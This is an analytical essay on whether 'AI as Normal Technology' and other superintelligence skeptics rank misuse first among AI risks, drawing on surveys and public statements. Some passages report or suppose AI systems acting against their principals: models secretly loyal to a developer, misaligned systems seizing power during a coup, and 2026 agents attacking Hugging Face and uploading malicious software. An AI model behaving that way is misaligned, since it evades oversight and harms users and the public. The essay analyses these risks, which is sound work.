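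"AI as Normal Technology" advises remaining ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse if the companies and officials who benefit from them defend their position. Policymakers therefore have to judge which mistake would be harder to undo, even if they consider AI "normal."

### The case that AI could enable a seizure of power

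Research on AI-enabled coups treats concentration of power as a sudden, deliberate danger. Tom Davidson, of the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, published a paper on it in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Davidson worries that AI could remove a basic limit on rulers, who have always needed other people to fight for them and keep the economy running. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike, but a small group whose AI systems did both jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

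In his 80,000 Hours interview with Davidson, Wiblin (2025) discussed three ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing military, a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, or an elected leader could dismantle the checks on their power. Someone who helped develop an AI system could also make it secretly loyal to themselves while it appeared to serve its users.

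A secret loyalty is a problem for the normal-technology view, which holds that most opportunities to prevent harm come at deployment. The loyalty would already be in the system when an army or a ministry bought it. Audits might find it, but only if the developer gave outsiders enough access. The discussion with Davidson also covered transparency as a factor in the risk, along with how far AI automates AI research and how quickly its capabilities improve.

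Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion is a partial reply. An army that adopts AI over decades will rely on human soldiers for a long time, and a private group would need factories and weapons that are hard to hide. But they excluded military AI from their 2025 analysis, so they haven't shown that armies will adopt it slowly. Slow diffusion also gives little protection against an elected leader who already controls the police and the civil service. That leader could begin with ordinary surveillance and gradually replace officials who might refuse an order.

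This third path overlaps with the democratic backsliding on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, although some taxonomies would count it as misuse. They and Davidson could be describing the same government, but they would emphasize the institutions that let it gather so much power, while Davidson would emphasize the people who meant to seize that power. Davidson's scenarios depend on reasoning about what AI could make possible, not on a record of past AI-enabled coups, so their likelihood is as hard to estimate as that of other AI catastrophes. That uncertainty doesn't make them less severe.

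The danger of a coup also strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against central control of AI. If a government restricted the most powerful AI to a few trusted organizations, anyone who captured those organizations would gain a great advantage. So someone who ranks deliberate seizure of power first may agree with them on this point. However, wide access wouldn't be enough to prevent a coup if one company's private systems improved so fast that the models available to everyone else were too weak to counter them.

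A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves. An attempted coup would thus remove the human supervision that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to control misaligned AI.

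## Whether "misuse-first" is a fair reading

In their clearest ranking, Narayanan and Kapoor put systemic harms first, so anyone who calls them misuse-first has to infer this from their other arguments. The most promising way to do so is by elimination.

### The argument by elimination

Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to discount every danger they consider potentially catastrophic except misuse. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk, and they expect commercial incentives and regulation to prevent most accidents. Arms races matter mainly as a cause of accidents, so the same reasoning covers them.

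The reasons the other dangers dropped out make the argument look stronger still. Narayanan and Kapoor are calm mainly because they expect people to stay in control of AI and expect AI to spread slowly. Human control is a reason not to fear a runaway system, but it doesn't protect against people who want to hurt others, since a terrorist whose AI does exactly what he asks is in full control of it. Attackers also don't have to wait for AI to spread slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026.

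The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay also counts part of the danger from rivalry between countries as misuse. It expresses doubt that countries will race to adopt AI carelessly, but excludes cyberattacks on foreign countries from that discussion because they are misuse rather than accidents.

Leaving misalignment off the list of risks fairly reflects what Narayanan and Kapoor believe, because they argue that a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely. Their calling misalignment speculative would not be enough reason by itself, since a speculative risk can be large.

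The step about accidents is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor write that when people find new high-stakes uses for AI, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers. That is reassuring about later crashes, but waiting for the first accident before regulating is not good enough when that accident could be catastrophic. The step has looked weaker still since September 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had expected too much caution from companies.

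The argument for a misuse-first reading depends on the assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor stop worrying about a risk once they have proposed a remedy for it. But they also propose remedies for misuse, such as email filters, better-defended software and screening of orders for biological materials. If proposing a remedy took a risk out of the ranking, misuse would be taken out too, and there would be no risks left to rank.

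Misuse stays on the list only if one can show that the remedies "AI as Normal Technology" proposes for it are worse than those it proposes for accidents. A critic could make a good case for this, given how quickly AI's hacking ability grew in 2026. But that would show that the paper's arguments handle misuse worse than any other danger, not that the paper ranks misuse first.

Weak remedies for misuse wouldn't by themselves make it the largest remaining danger, because that also depends on how large each danger was to begin with. Suppose, with invented figures, that without safeguards accidents would kill 1,000 people a year and misuse would kill 200. If safeguards prevented 90 percent of the accident deaths but only 60 percent of the misuse deaths, accidents would still kill 100 people a year and misuse would kill 80.

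Even if the process of elimination worked, misuse would rank first only among catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic harms above all catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology. They also write in their introduction that the downsides of AI will probably mirror those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and their only example is inequality. Someone who ranked misuse first would more naturally have mentioned crime or terrorism.

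A defender of the label could argue that most arguments about AI risk are about catastrophes, so "first" should mean first among catastrophic risks. That usage is reasonable if the speaker explains it. Otherwise, a listener will assume that Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about terrorists than about inequality, when they have written the opposite.

### The "own ends" passage

The sentence that best supports the "misuse-first" label comes from the essay's discussion of policy. After explaining that defending against superintelligence would require central control over AI, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "more concerned about risks that arise from people using AI for their own ends". Quoted only that far, the sentence sounds misuse-first.

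The passage continues, however, with four examples: terrorism, cyberwarfare, undermining democracy, and "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities". Narayanan and Kapoor call the last of these the most common. Terrorism and cyberwarfare are misuse in the narrow sense. Undermining democracy may be too, depending on what the person intends. Extractive practices, such as a company using AI to hold down wages, are misuse only in the broad sense. So the example they call the most common isn't what they mean by "misuse" elsewhere in the essay.

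It is hard to believe that terrorism is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern and that they mention business practices only for completeness, even though "most common" doesn't mean "worst". In the next sentence, they propose defending against the whole category by keeping power and resources from gathering in a few hands, often by giving more people access to powerful AI. This is a natural remedy for companies that exploit their customers, or for a government that has become too strong. It would be an odd choice if terrorists were the main concern, because wide access gives them better tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders also benefit, but that is a reason to tolerate the remedy's effect on terrorism and hardly a reason to choose it if terrorism were the main concern.

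The passage also compares too few risks to establish a ranking. It compares people pursuing their own ends with superintelligence and doesn't mention ordinary accidents. Someone could agree with all of it and still think that badly tested medical software will kill more people than terrorists will.

In their passage on systemic harms, Narayanan and Kapoor explain those harms in almost the same words as in this sentence, as the result of people and organizations using AI "to advance their own interests". But there they rank inequality and democratic backsliding above the catastrophic risks, which include misuse. Terrorism is therefore among the risks that worry them more in this sentence, but among those that worry them less in the passage on systemic harms.

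The simplest ranking that fits both passages puts systemic harms first, narrow misuse (deliberate attacks) second, and a runaway superintelligence last. Narayanan and Kapoor never set out this order, though. In the "own ends" sentence, they compare a whole group of dangers with superintelligence, so it doesn't establish that terrorism alone worries them more than superintelligence does.

The passage does make "AI as Normal Technology" misuse-first in the broad sense of "misuse". But that sense includes most systemic harms, so calling the paper misuse-first amounts to saying that it puts systemic harms first, and the label will make most people think of hackers and terrorists instead.

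### Who makes the charge

Critics have attacked the normal-technology view from several sides, mostly over other matters. The reply from the AI Futures Project argues against six theses that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor:

1. Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
2. Strict "speed limits" constrain AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
4. Control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk.
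5. Policymakers can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority.
6. Nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

None of the objections is to a misuse-first ranking. The objection about speculative risks comes closest, because it supplies a premise of the argument that misuse ranks first by elimination. But ranking misalignment too low is different from ranking misuse first, since systemic harms or accidents could rank first instead.

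Narayanan and Kapoor didn't answer the reply point by point. They said they preferred moderated conversations, of which they had held eight to ten in the previous year. They wrote in September 2025 that the reply "mostly talks past us", because they and Scott Alexander disagree about what their main differences are. Alexander puts great weight on whether AI will start to improve itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Much of the dispute has been about how far and how fast AI will advance, so the ranking of the remaining dangers has had little attention.

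Thompson cares about misuse and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are too calm about it, which is nearly the opposite of saying that they put it first. The "misuse-first" label is therefore best understood as an inference from Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, not a documented charge by these critics.

In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor described the 2025 essay as making separate arguments about slow effects on jobs and about "resilience to misuse risks". Someone who read only this summary would conclude that the safety half of the essay is about misuse. Eight months earlier, they had also divided their case into economics and safety, but had described the safety half as primarily an argument that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

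The difference probably reflects whom they were answering. In 2025 they contrasted their view with predictions of superintelligence, and in 2026 they answered Thompson, who had raised hacking and biological weapons. Neither summary treats systemic harms as a separate category, even though the original essay ranks them highest.

### Objections to the word "normal"

Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, attacks the view on different grounds in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave on November 23 in a California State University series on AI in education. She asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, which dealt with AI that does not work as advertised, and their essay the following year. She thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised, and that society may simply have become used to false claims about it.

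Her main objection is that "normal" makes AI sound like one more mundane technology in an inevitable march of progress. She wants people to ask who has the power to direct the technology. In support, she cites *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of how corporate and military interests shaped automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers are not independent agents of progress, because they need the approval of owners and government agencies to do their work.

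Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous and that Narayanan and Kapoor may have moved on. They had clearly moved on from the word "mundane", which they rejected more than a year before her talk. Their essay also opens by rejecting technological determinism, the idea that technology determines how society will develop. They later called their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because people and institutions could still bring about very different futures.

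Part of her criticism still holds. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI "is not going away" and won't become a niche product that most people can ignore, and they say they agree with AI's boosters on this. They acknowledge that individuals often decide against using AI for a particular task. But their framework is mostly about how technologies spread and how to manage the consequences, so it offers little help to a school that wants to refuse AI altogether.

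If Watters is right, Narayanan and Kapoor pay too little attention to power. She does not object that they pay too much attention to misuse. One can extend her argument to the word "misuse," which implies that someone has departed from a proper use. An employer that monitors its staff with AI as the vendor intended has not misused the product in that sense, but the staff may still be worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor's category of systemic harm can cover such a case, so they are closer to Watters than the title of her talk suggests.

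*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that the word "normal" makes humanlike machine minds sound too ordinary. Its author would regard such minds as conscious persons with legal rights, and compares their arrival to sharing the Earth with another intelligent form of life, as humans last did with the Neanderthals. This differs from Watters's objection that the word makes people too willing to accept AI. Neither objection is about which risk comes first.

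Narayanan and Kapoor also have some regrets about the word "normal". In the 2025 guide, they wrote that in an ideal world they would have called the essay simply "AI as Technology", but they kept "normal" to make clear that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence worldview.

### How the authors have described themselves since

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor correct a part of the essay that invites the misuse-first label. The essay had presented resilience as their approach to catastrophic risks, so readers who judged their priorities by their remedies could reasonably have concluded that they were preparing mainly for sudden disasters such as terrorist attacks. In the guide, they write that resilience "also has an important role in dealing with more diffuse risks", which build up across many people without a single dramatic moment, and that they had not made this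 clear enough. Their preference for resilience is therefore weak evidence of which danger they put first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples count more directly against the "misuse-first" label. The harmful surprises they mention are some effects of chatbots that flatter their users, which require no malicious user. They chose the use of AI to manipulate elections, a standard example of misuse, as their example of a danger that many people had called imminent but that had not materialized. Their newsletter had already examined 78 election deepfakes. Someone can rank misuse first and still admit that others have exaggerated one form of it, but nothing in the guide suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor thought other forms deserved first place.

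The guide also gives reason to doubt that the normal-technology view ranks risks at all. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect between AI and society, and that the thesis doesn't depend on any specific impact. They think anyone who shares this account holds the normal-technology view. A hospital's head of security and a labor economist could agree that AI's dangers arise mostly when people deploy it and that institutions have many chances to intervene. The head of security could still worry most about ransomware, and the economist about wages.

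This is hard to reconcile with the essay, which says that if AI is normal technology, it follows that systemic harms are important. The best solution is to treat the ranking as Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion from the framework, which others who accept it may dispute. Either way, "the normal-technology view ranks misuse first" is a poor description, because it is inaccurate about the two people who named the view, and nobody else who holds it has to adopt any particular ranking.

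Narayanan and Kapoor also reject being called skeptics. They wrote that only people in "the Silicon Valley bubble" could consider their view skeptical. They said they seem to expect larger effects on work than many economists who study the subject. Those effects are an obvious candidate, besides misuse, for their top concern.

Narayanan presented the framework to a wider audience on October 9, 2026, in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, a podcast interview on The Ezra Klein Show. The title recalls the essay's distinction between capability and power. The episode's description presents the dispute as being about what kind of technology AI is. AI might be a sort of "alien mind" that makes historical comparisons useless, or it might be similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that society has "a road map to deal with it". This is the show's summary, and it doesn't rank the dangers of AI.

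### Cyber and biological danger in 2026

The best recent evidence for the "misuse-first" label is how much Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2026. Someone who read only those essays could easily think misuse had become their main concern.

However, much of that subject matter came from other people and outside events. The May essay takes up cyberattacks and biological weapons because Thompson had raised both. Its discussion of biology is brief and begins with the claim that the same analysis applies there as in cybersecurity. The September essay, which is more than 13,000 words long, responds to that summer's loss-of-control incidents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and others had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Because those incidents involved hacking, the essay would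 have discussed it even if its authors feared something else more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other work gives a different impression. The day after they replied to Thompson, they and three colleagues published a critique of Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code.

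In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced plans to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. One of the first aims of their new organization, STABL, is to measure progress toward self-improving AI. All of this work aims to find out what AI can do. It may help defenders, but people who put misuse first would probably have started by studying attackers and their victims.

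Even if critics chose the question, Kapoor and Narayanan's answer was their own judgment, and it was a real change from 2025. They could have said that the danger from hacking was small. Instead, by September they thought that agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that the evidence was strong enough to warrant urgent action even though nobody could yet be certain that attackers would gain the advantage.

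"Urgent" doesn't mean "most important", though. A city might repair a cracked dam before it improves its schools without believing that floods matter more than education. Kapoor and Narayanan called cyberoffense "one urgent risk" while explaining their general approach to safety, which is to identify specific risks and address each one. Cyberoffense includes attacks by runaway agents as well as by criminals, so "cyber-first" would describe what they consider urgent better than "misuse-first".

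The evidence that biological misuse has become a higher priority for them is weaker. They discussed it in May because Thompson had, and in September they listed it among other specific risks that deserve similar investment. The book they plan to publish in 2027 should be a better guide to their priorities, because they will choose its subjects themselves.

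## Whether the label fits other skeptics of superintelligence

"Misuse-first" fits only some well-known skeptics of superintelligence. Several worry more about AI companies than about criminals who use AI, and others worry most about effects on workers or unreliable software. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and the economics blogger Noah Smith have recently emphasized malicious users, but neither bases this concern on doubts about AI's power.

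### What skeptics doubt

People can doubt that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, or that it would escape human control, and each doubt affects a ranking of AI risks differently. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody needs to prepare for it, though weaker systems can still act against their developers' wishes. If it is possible but distant, it ranks lower for now. But someone who is confident that people could control a superintelligence has more reason to worry about misuse, because a system that followed orders would be more useful to a dictator than one that pursued its own goals.

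Many skeptics criticize the idea of superintelligence without ranking any dangers. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that utopian hype and panic about rogue machine minds both depend on misleading metaphors. One example, from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", which implies that the software normally perceives the truth. A person could accept this argument and still rank terrorists, employers or faulty software as the greatest danger.

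Henry Farrell, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, regards AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, that recombines existing knowledge. He points out that past industrial revolutions took decades. In *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, an interview with Sahay (2026), he criticized researchers at AI companies for fixating on alignment while neglecting basic cybersecurity. Better cybersecurity helps against both attackers and runaway agents, so his criticism doesn't show which he fears more.

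### Andreessen and malicious users

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen actually makes the argument by elimination that a critic might attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* considers five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last. He thinks a machine takeover makes no sense because AI is code that people build, own and control, and it doesn't want anything.

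Andreessen ranks misuse first among these five fears, but he doesn't consider it a reason to slow AI down. He argues that most crimes people might commit with AI are already illegal, and that defenders can use AI too. This makes him a misuse-first skeptic who is close to seeing no large risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor rank misuse below systemic harms, yet they want new laws and public spending to defend against it. Someone who ranks misuse first doesn't necessarily worry about it more than someone who ranks it lower.

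Andreessen then adds that China winning the AI race and spreading its use of AI to control people is a greater danger than any of the five. This is misuse in the broad sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably classify much of it as a systemic risk.

### LeCun, Whittaker and the power of AI companies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI will destroy humanity. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent.

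LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but doubts that large language models will do so. He thinks engineers can design advanced systems to pursue safe goals within fixed limits. If he is right that they can be controlled, the important question is who will own them.

In October 2023, LeCun wrote to the physicist Max Tegmark on X that campaigns to stoke fear of AI would leave a small number of companies in control of the technology. He said this kept him up at night because of what it would mean for democracy and cultural diversity. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and had a commercial interest in resisting limits on open release. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion without working for an AI company.

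Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, also puts corporate power first, but she is much more hostile to the industry. She co-founded the AI Now Institute and has called warnings about machine takeover a distraction from the power of AI companies. In her view, AI grew out of a business model based on mass surveillance, because only a few companies had collected the necessary data and could afford the computers.

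At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, Whittaker applied this concern to AI agents. An agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends needs access to a web browser, payment details, a calendar and private messages. Much of that data would probably have to leave the user's device for processing. Such an agent could endanger people's privacy even if it followed instructions perfectly and no criminal attacked it.

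Whittaker is misuse-first in the broad sense, because she objects to companies advancing their own interests at the public's expense. The label fits LeCun less well. He fears that a few companies will control AI, even if each behaves lawfully, and he blames people who try to prevent a catastrophe by restricting access. Neither is misuse-first in the narrow sense, because users who intend harm are not their main concern.

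### Harm to workers and the public

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject the whole debate about superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they argue that "artificial intelligence" is mainly a marketing term, and that people who predict doom help sell the technology by exaggerating its power. They emphasize harms that are already happening, including worse jobs, automated decisions about public services, surveillance and the use of artists' work without consent. They think AI is more likely to make a person's job worse than to replace that person.

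Some of these harms involve companies that knowingly profit at other people's expense, but others come from officials who believe a sales pitch and buy software that doesn't work. The systemic category describes Bender and Hanna's concerns better than misuse does.

Their doubts about capability now look weaker than their concerns about work. Constantin (2026) reports in *'The most dangerous thing'* that by 2026 AI models were finding security bugs in code that people had checked for more than 20 years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's power is mostly hype. But it doesn't refute the claim that employers will use AI to make jobs worse, and more capable software might make this easier.

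Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, is harder to classify. He doubts that current methods will soon produce human-level AI but accepts that some future method might. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that an AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. His immediate concern was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems with many users and wide access to the world.

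That concern covers both accidents and misuse. An unreliable chatbot can mislead a patient without anyone meaning harm, but Marcus also worried that criminals and terrorists would use such systems. His 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, lists twelve immediate threats from generative AI. Deliberate political disinformation comes first, and the list also includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, but other threats, such as bias and overreliance on unreliable software, require no malicious user. Misuse is therefore prominent in his account, but he emphasizes the careless release of unreliable technology as the common cause.

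| Skeptic | Attitude to superintelligence | Main concern | Does "misuse-first" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen (2023) | Dismisses a takeover because AI has no wants | China winning the AI race; otherwise, misuse | Yes, but he thinks existing law and AI defenses can manage it |
| Marcus (2023–2024) | Doubts that current methods will lead there soon | Unreliable AI in wide use | Partly |
| LeCun (2023) | Expects it eventually, by other methods and under control | A few companies controlling AI | No |
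| Whittaker (2023–2025) | Considers the warnings a distraction | Corporate power and surveillance | Only in the broad sense |
| Bender and Hanna (2025) | Reject the idea as hype | Harm to workers and the public | No |

Most of these statements were made before AI's hacking ability improved rapidly in 2026, so Marcus or Andreessen could have ranked cyberattacks higher since then without changing their minds about superintelligence.

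### Gates fears misuse because AI is powerful

A person can rank misuse above runaway AI without doubting superintelligence, as Gates does. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he rejects the normal-technology view's central comparison, calling it "totally misleading" to expect AI to affect society as personal computers and the internet did. He describes AI as the first technology that can think like a human and expects it to soon be substantially better than people at most tasks.

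In 2023, Gates called AI's risks "real but manageable". But in September 2026, he told the television program *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that could kill a billion people. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates ranks the "imminent risk" of bad actors using AI above the longer-term risk of AI escaping human control.

Two days after the broadcast, the podcast host Ezra Klein published an interview in which Gates said that AI had crossed both a cyber and a biological threshold early in the year. Constantin reports that Gates's evidence on cyberattacks was AI's success at finding old bugs, and that he named the models that led up to Anthropic's Mythos. On biology, Gates said that designing a new pathogen had once required the resources of a nation state, but that small groups could now do it.

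The claim about cyberattacks is better supported, because the AI Security Institute has watched models break into simulated networks. Someone who designs a pathogen still has to produce and release it. Gates's statement that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions is a judgment about that whole process, so a test of a model's biological knowledge could not establish it.

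Gates's ranking also depends on timing. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year from now on, while loss of control of AI has no chance for ten years and a 3 percent chance each year after that. Over the next five years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5 percent from misuse and zero from loss of control. Over 30 years, it is 26 percent from misuse and 46 percent from loss of control. Someone who accepts these figures could rank misuse first today and still expect loss of control to become the greater danger later. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible would not have that reason to expect the order to change.

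Gates has also put other concerns first when discussing AI more generally. In January 2026, GeekWire's *Bill Gates says there's no upper limit on AI* described bioterrorism as his top AI concern. But his August *Guest essay*, abridged from a memo, asked how to keep AI from widening the divide between rich and poor and how to protect people who lose their livelihoods. He said answering these questions and acting on the answers should be the world's top priority.

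In the August essay, Gates discusses job losses before malicious users. He then warns that the same tools will concentrate power where it already exists, for example by making it easier for governments to manipulate public opinion. He adds that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers didn't intend. He also told Axios that AI control was among the risks "flashing either yellow or red" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026).

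Gates's December letter also covers much more than misuse. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists his seven proposals, including preparing for job losses, testing powerful models and protecting children from AI companions. Defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats come seventh, though the list may not be in order of priority. The description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026) mentions mass job loss alongside cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

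The label "misuse-first" fits Gates when he compares imminent catastrophes. It is doubtful as a description of his policy priorities, because in August he said his top priority was fairness and protection for the vulnerable.

Gates's remedies also differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's. He wants safeguards and monitoring in every AI model, including openly released ones, which would have to run on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place. He argues that a kill switch wouldn't be enough, because authorities trying to stop malicious users need records of what those users are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on downstream defenses and worry about the power that such monitoring gives governments.

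Gates and Narayanan and Kapoor agree on some practical problems, however. Gates complained that Anthropic had set the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too strictly, so people asking about cancer got a less capable model. His complaint resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to training models to refuse requests, but he still wants filters and monitoring.

Klein also asked Gates about the view that legal liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. According to Klein, this is the governing view in Washington. Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars face safety rules as well as lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation where market incentives fail, so the argument that AI resembles earlier technologies doesn't imply that companies can regulate themselves.

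### Smith's obedient model

Smith gives a clearer example of a misuse-first position. Introducing *AI biosecurity*, a conversation published on December 4 (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith called AI biosecurity the most pressing and important issue facing humanity. This ranks it above all other risks, including those that don't involve AI.

Smith compares the human body to computer code because both have vulnerabilities. Viruses exploit the body's weaknesses by accident as they spread, but a person with sufficiently capable AI could look for those weaknesses on purpose. Smith thinks the wave of cyberattacks shows that plenty of people would be willing to use AI to cause mass death. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a hacker can test an attack thousands of times on a computer, while someone designing a virus needs laboratory work to find out whether it works as intended.

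The scenario in Smith (2026), *Here's how we're all going to die*, is set in 2029. An angry 16-year-old finds a Chinese model with its safeguards removed and asks it to help destroy humanity. The model isn't among the most advanced of its time, and Smith describes it as "well-aligned", meaning it does what the user tells it to and nothing more.

That detail makes this a case of misuse rather than misalignment. A model that was better aligned in Smith's sense would follow the teenager's instructions even more faithfully. Companies usually define alignment more broadly and also train models to refuse dangerous requests. But that training doesn't stop anyone who can remove it from a downloaded model, so Smith's scenario requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with goals of its own.

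The scenario also depends on the model finding a laboratory that will make dangerous viruses and ship them to a teenager. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at this step, by screening orders and controlling access to materials. Their remedy is compatible with Smith's fear, but they disagree with Smith about how urgent the danger is, and perhaps about how likely it is that every laboratory will refuse.

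None of this makes Smith a skeptic of superintelligence. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) discussed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Smith responded that AI safety advocates needed to make both skeptics and China "properly scared". That response doesn't show how likely he thinks an AI takeover is, but it would be odd to count him among those who dismiss the danger.

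### What surveys of AI researchers show

Field's survey asked experts directly whether they regard AI as a controllable tool, which is helpful because the opinions of a few famous people cannot show how most skeptics rank AI's risks. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents had to have taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year.

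Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These were the results for the five statements that Field used to distinguish two worldviews:

| Statement, slightly shortened | Worldview | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Controllable tool | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Controllable tool | 43% |
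| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

People who agreed with one "tool" statement tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the "agent" statements. But the two groups overlapped. Since 43 percent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, if the same people answered both questions. The two views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

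These respondents may have been thinking of different catastrophes. One person who believes AI will remain a tool could worry about bioterrorism, and another about a stock market crash caused by faulty trading software. Field didn't ask participants to rank sources of risk, so the survey cannot show whether the "tool" group put misuse first.

The survey's written answers suggest that some of them wouldn't. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one participant wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another said the mistake was to expect catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating structural harms, such as inequality and fake news. These two selected comments show only that such views exist among AI experts.

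Malicious use appears in Field's study mainly as a neutral comparison. Each participant read one of four passages, three of which contained warnings about advanced technology. Field chose the fourth, a magazine article about a way to block malicious use of AI, as a baseline because it didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk. The passages had no clear effect on participants' opinions.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to hold "tool" beliefs. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse is also possible, because people who already consider AI dangerous have more reason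 to read about AI safety.

The sample is too small to support fine comparisons. Only about ten participants were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the study. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey also predates the hacking tests and loss-of-control incidents of 2026, which could have changed opinions about both misuse and control.

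A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts did ask about different dangers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, conducted in 2023, asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern were highest for these five:

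- The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes: 86 percent
- Manipulation of large-scale public opinion: 79 percent
- Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73 percent
- Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73 percent
- AI making economic inequality worse: 71 percent

These ratings are weak evidence that AI researchers as a whole rank misuse first, even though most of the scenarios usually involve somebody using AI deliberately. The researchers rated each scenario separately and didn't have to choose one, and the gap between engineered viruses and inequality is only two percentage points. A rating of "substantial" concern could also reflect a scenario's likelihood, its severity or both.

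Neither survey reports how skeptics of superintelligence rank the risks. The overall results can't show this, because skeptics may rank them differently from everyone else. For example, suppose 40 of 100 researchers doubt that superintelligence is coming, and 10 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60 put misuse first. Misuse would then be the top concern of 55% of all the researchers but only 25% of the skeptics.
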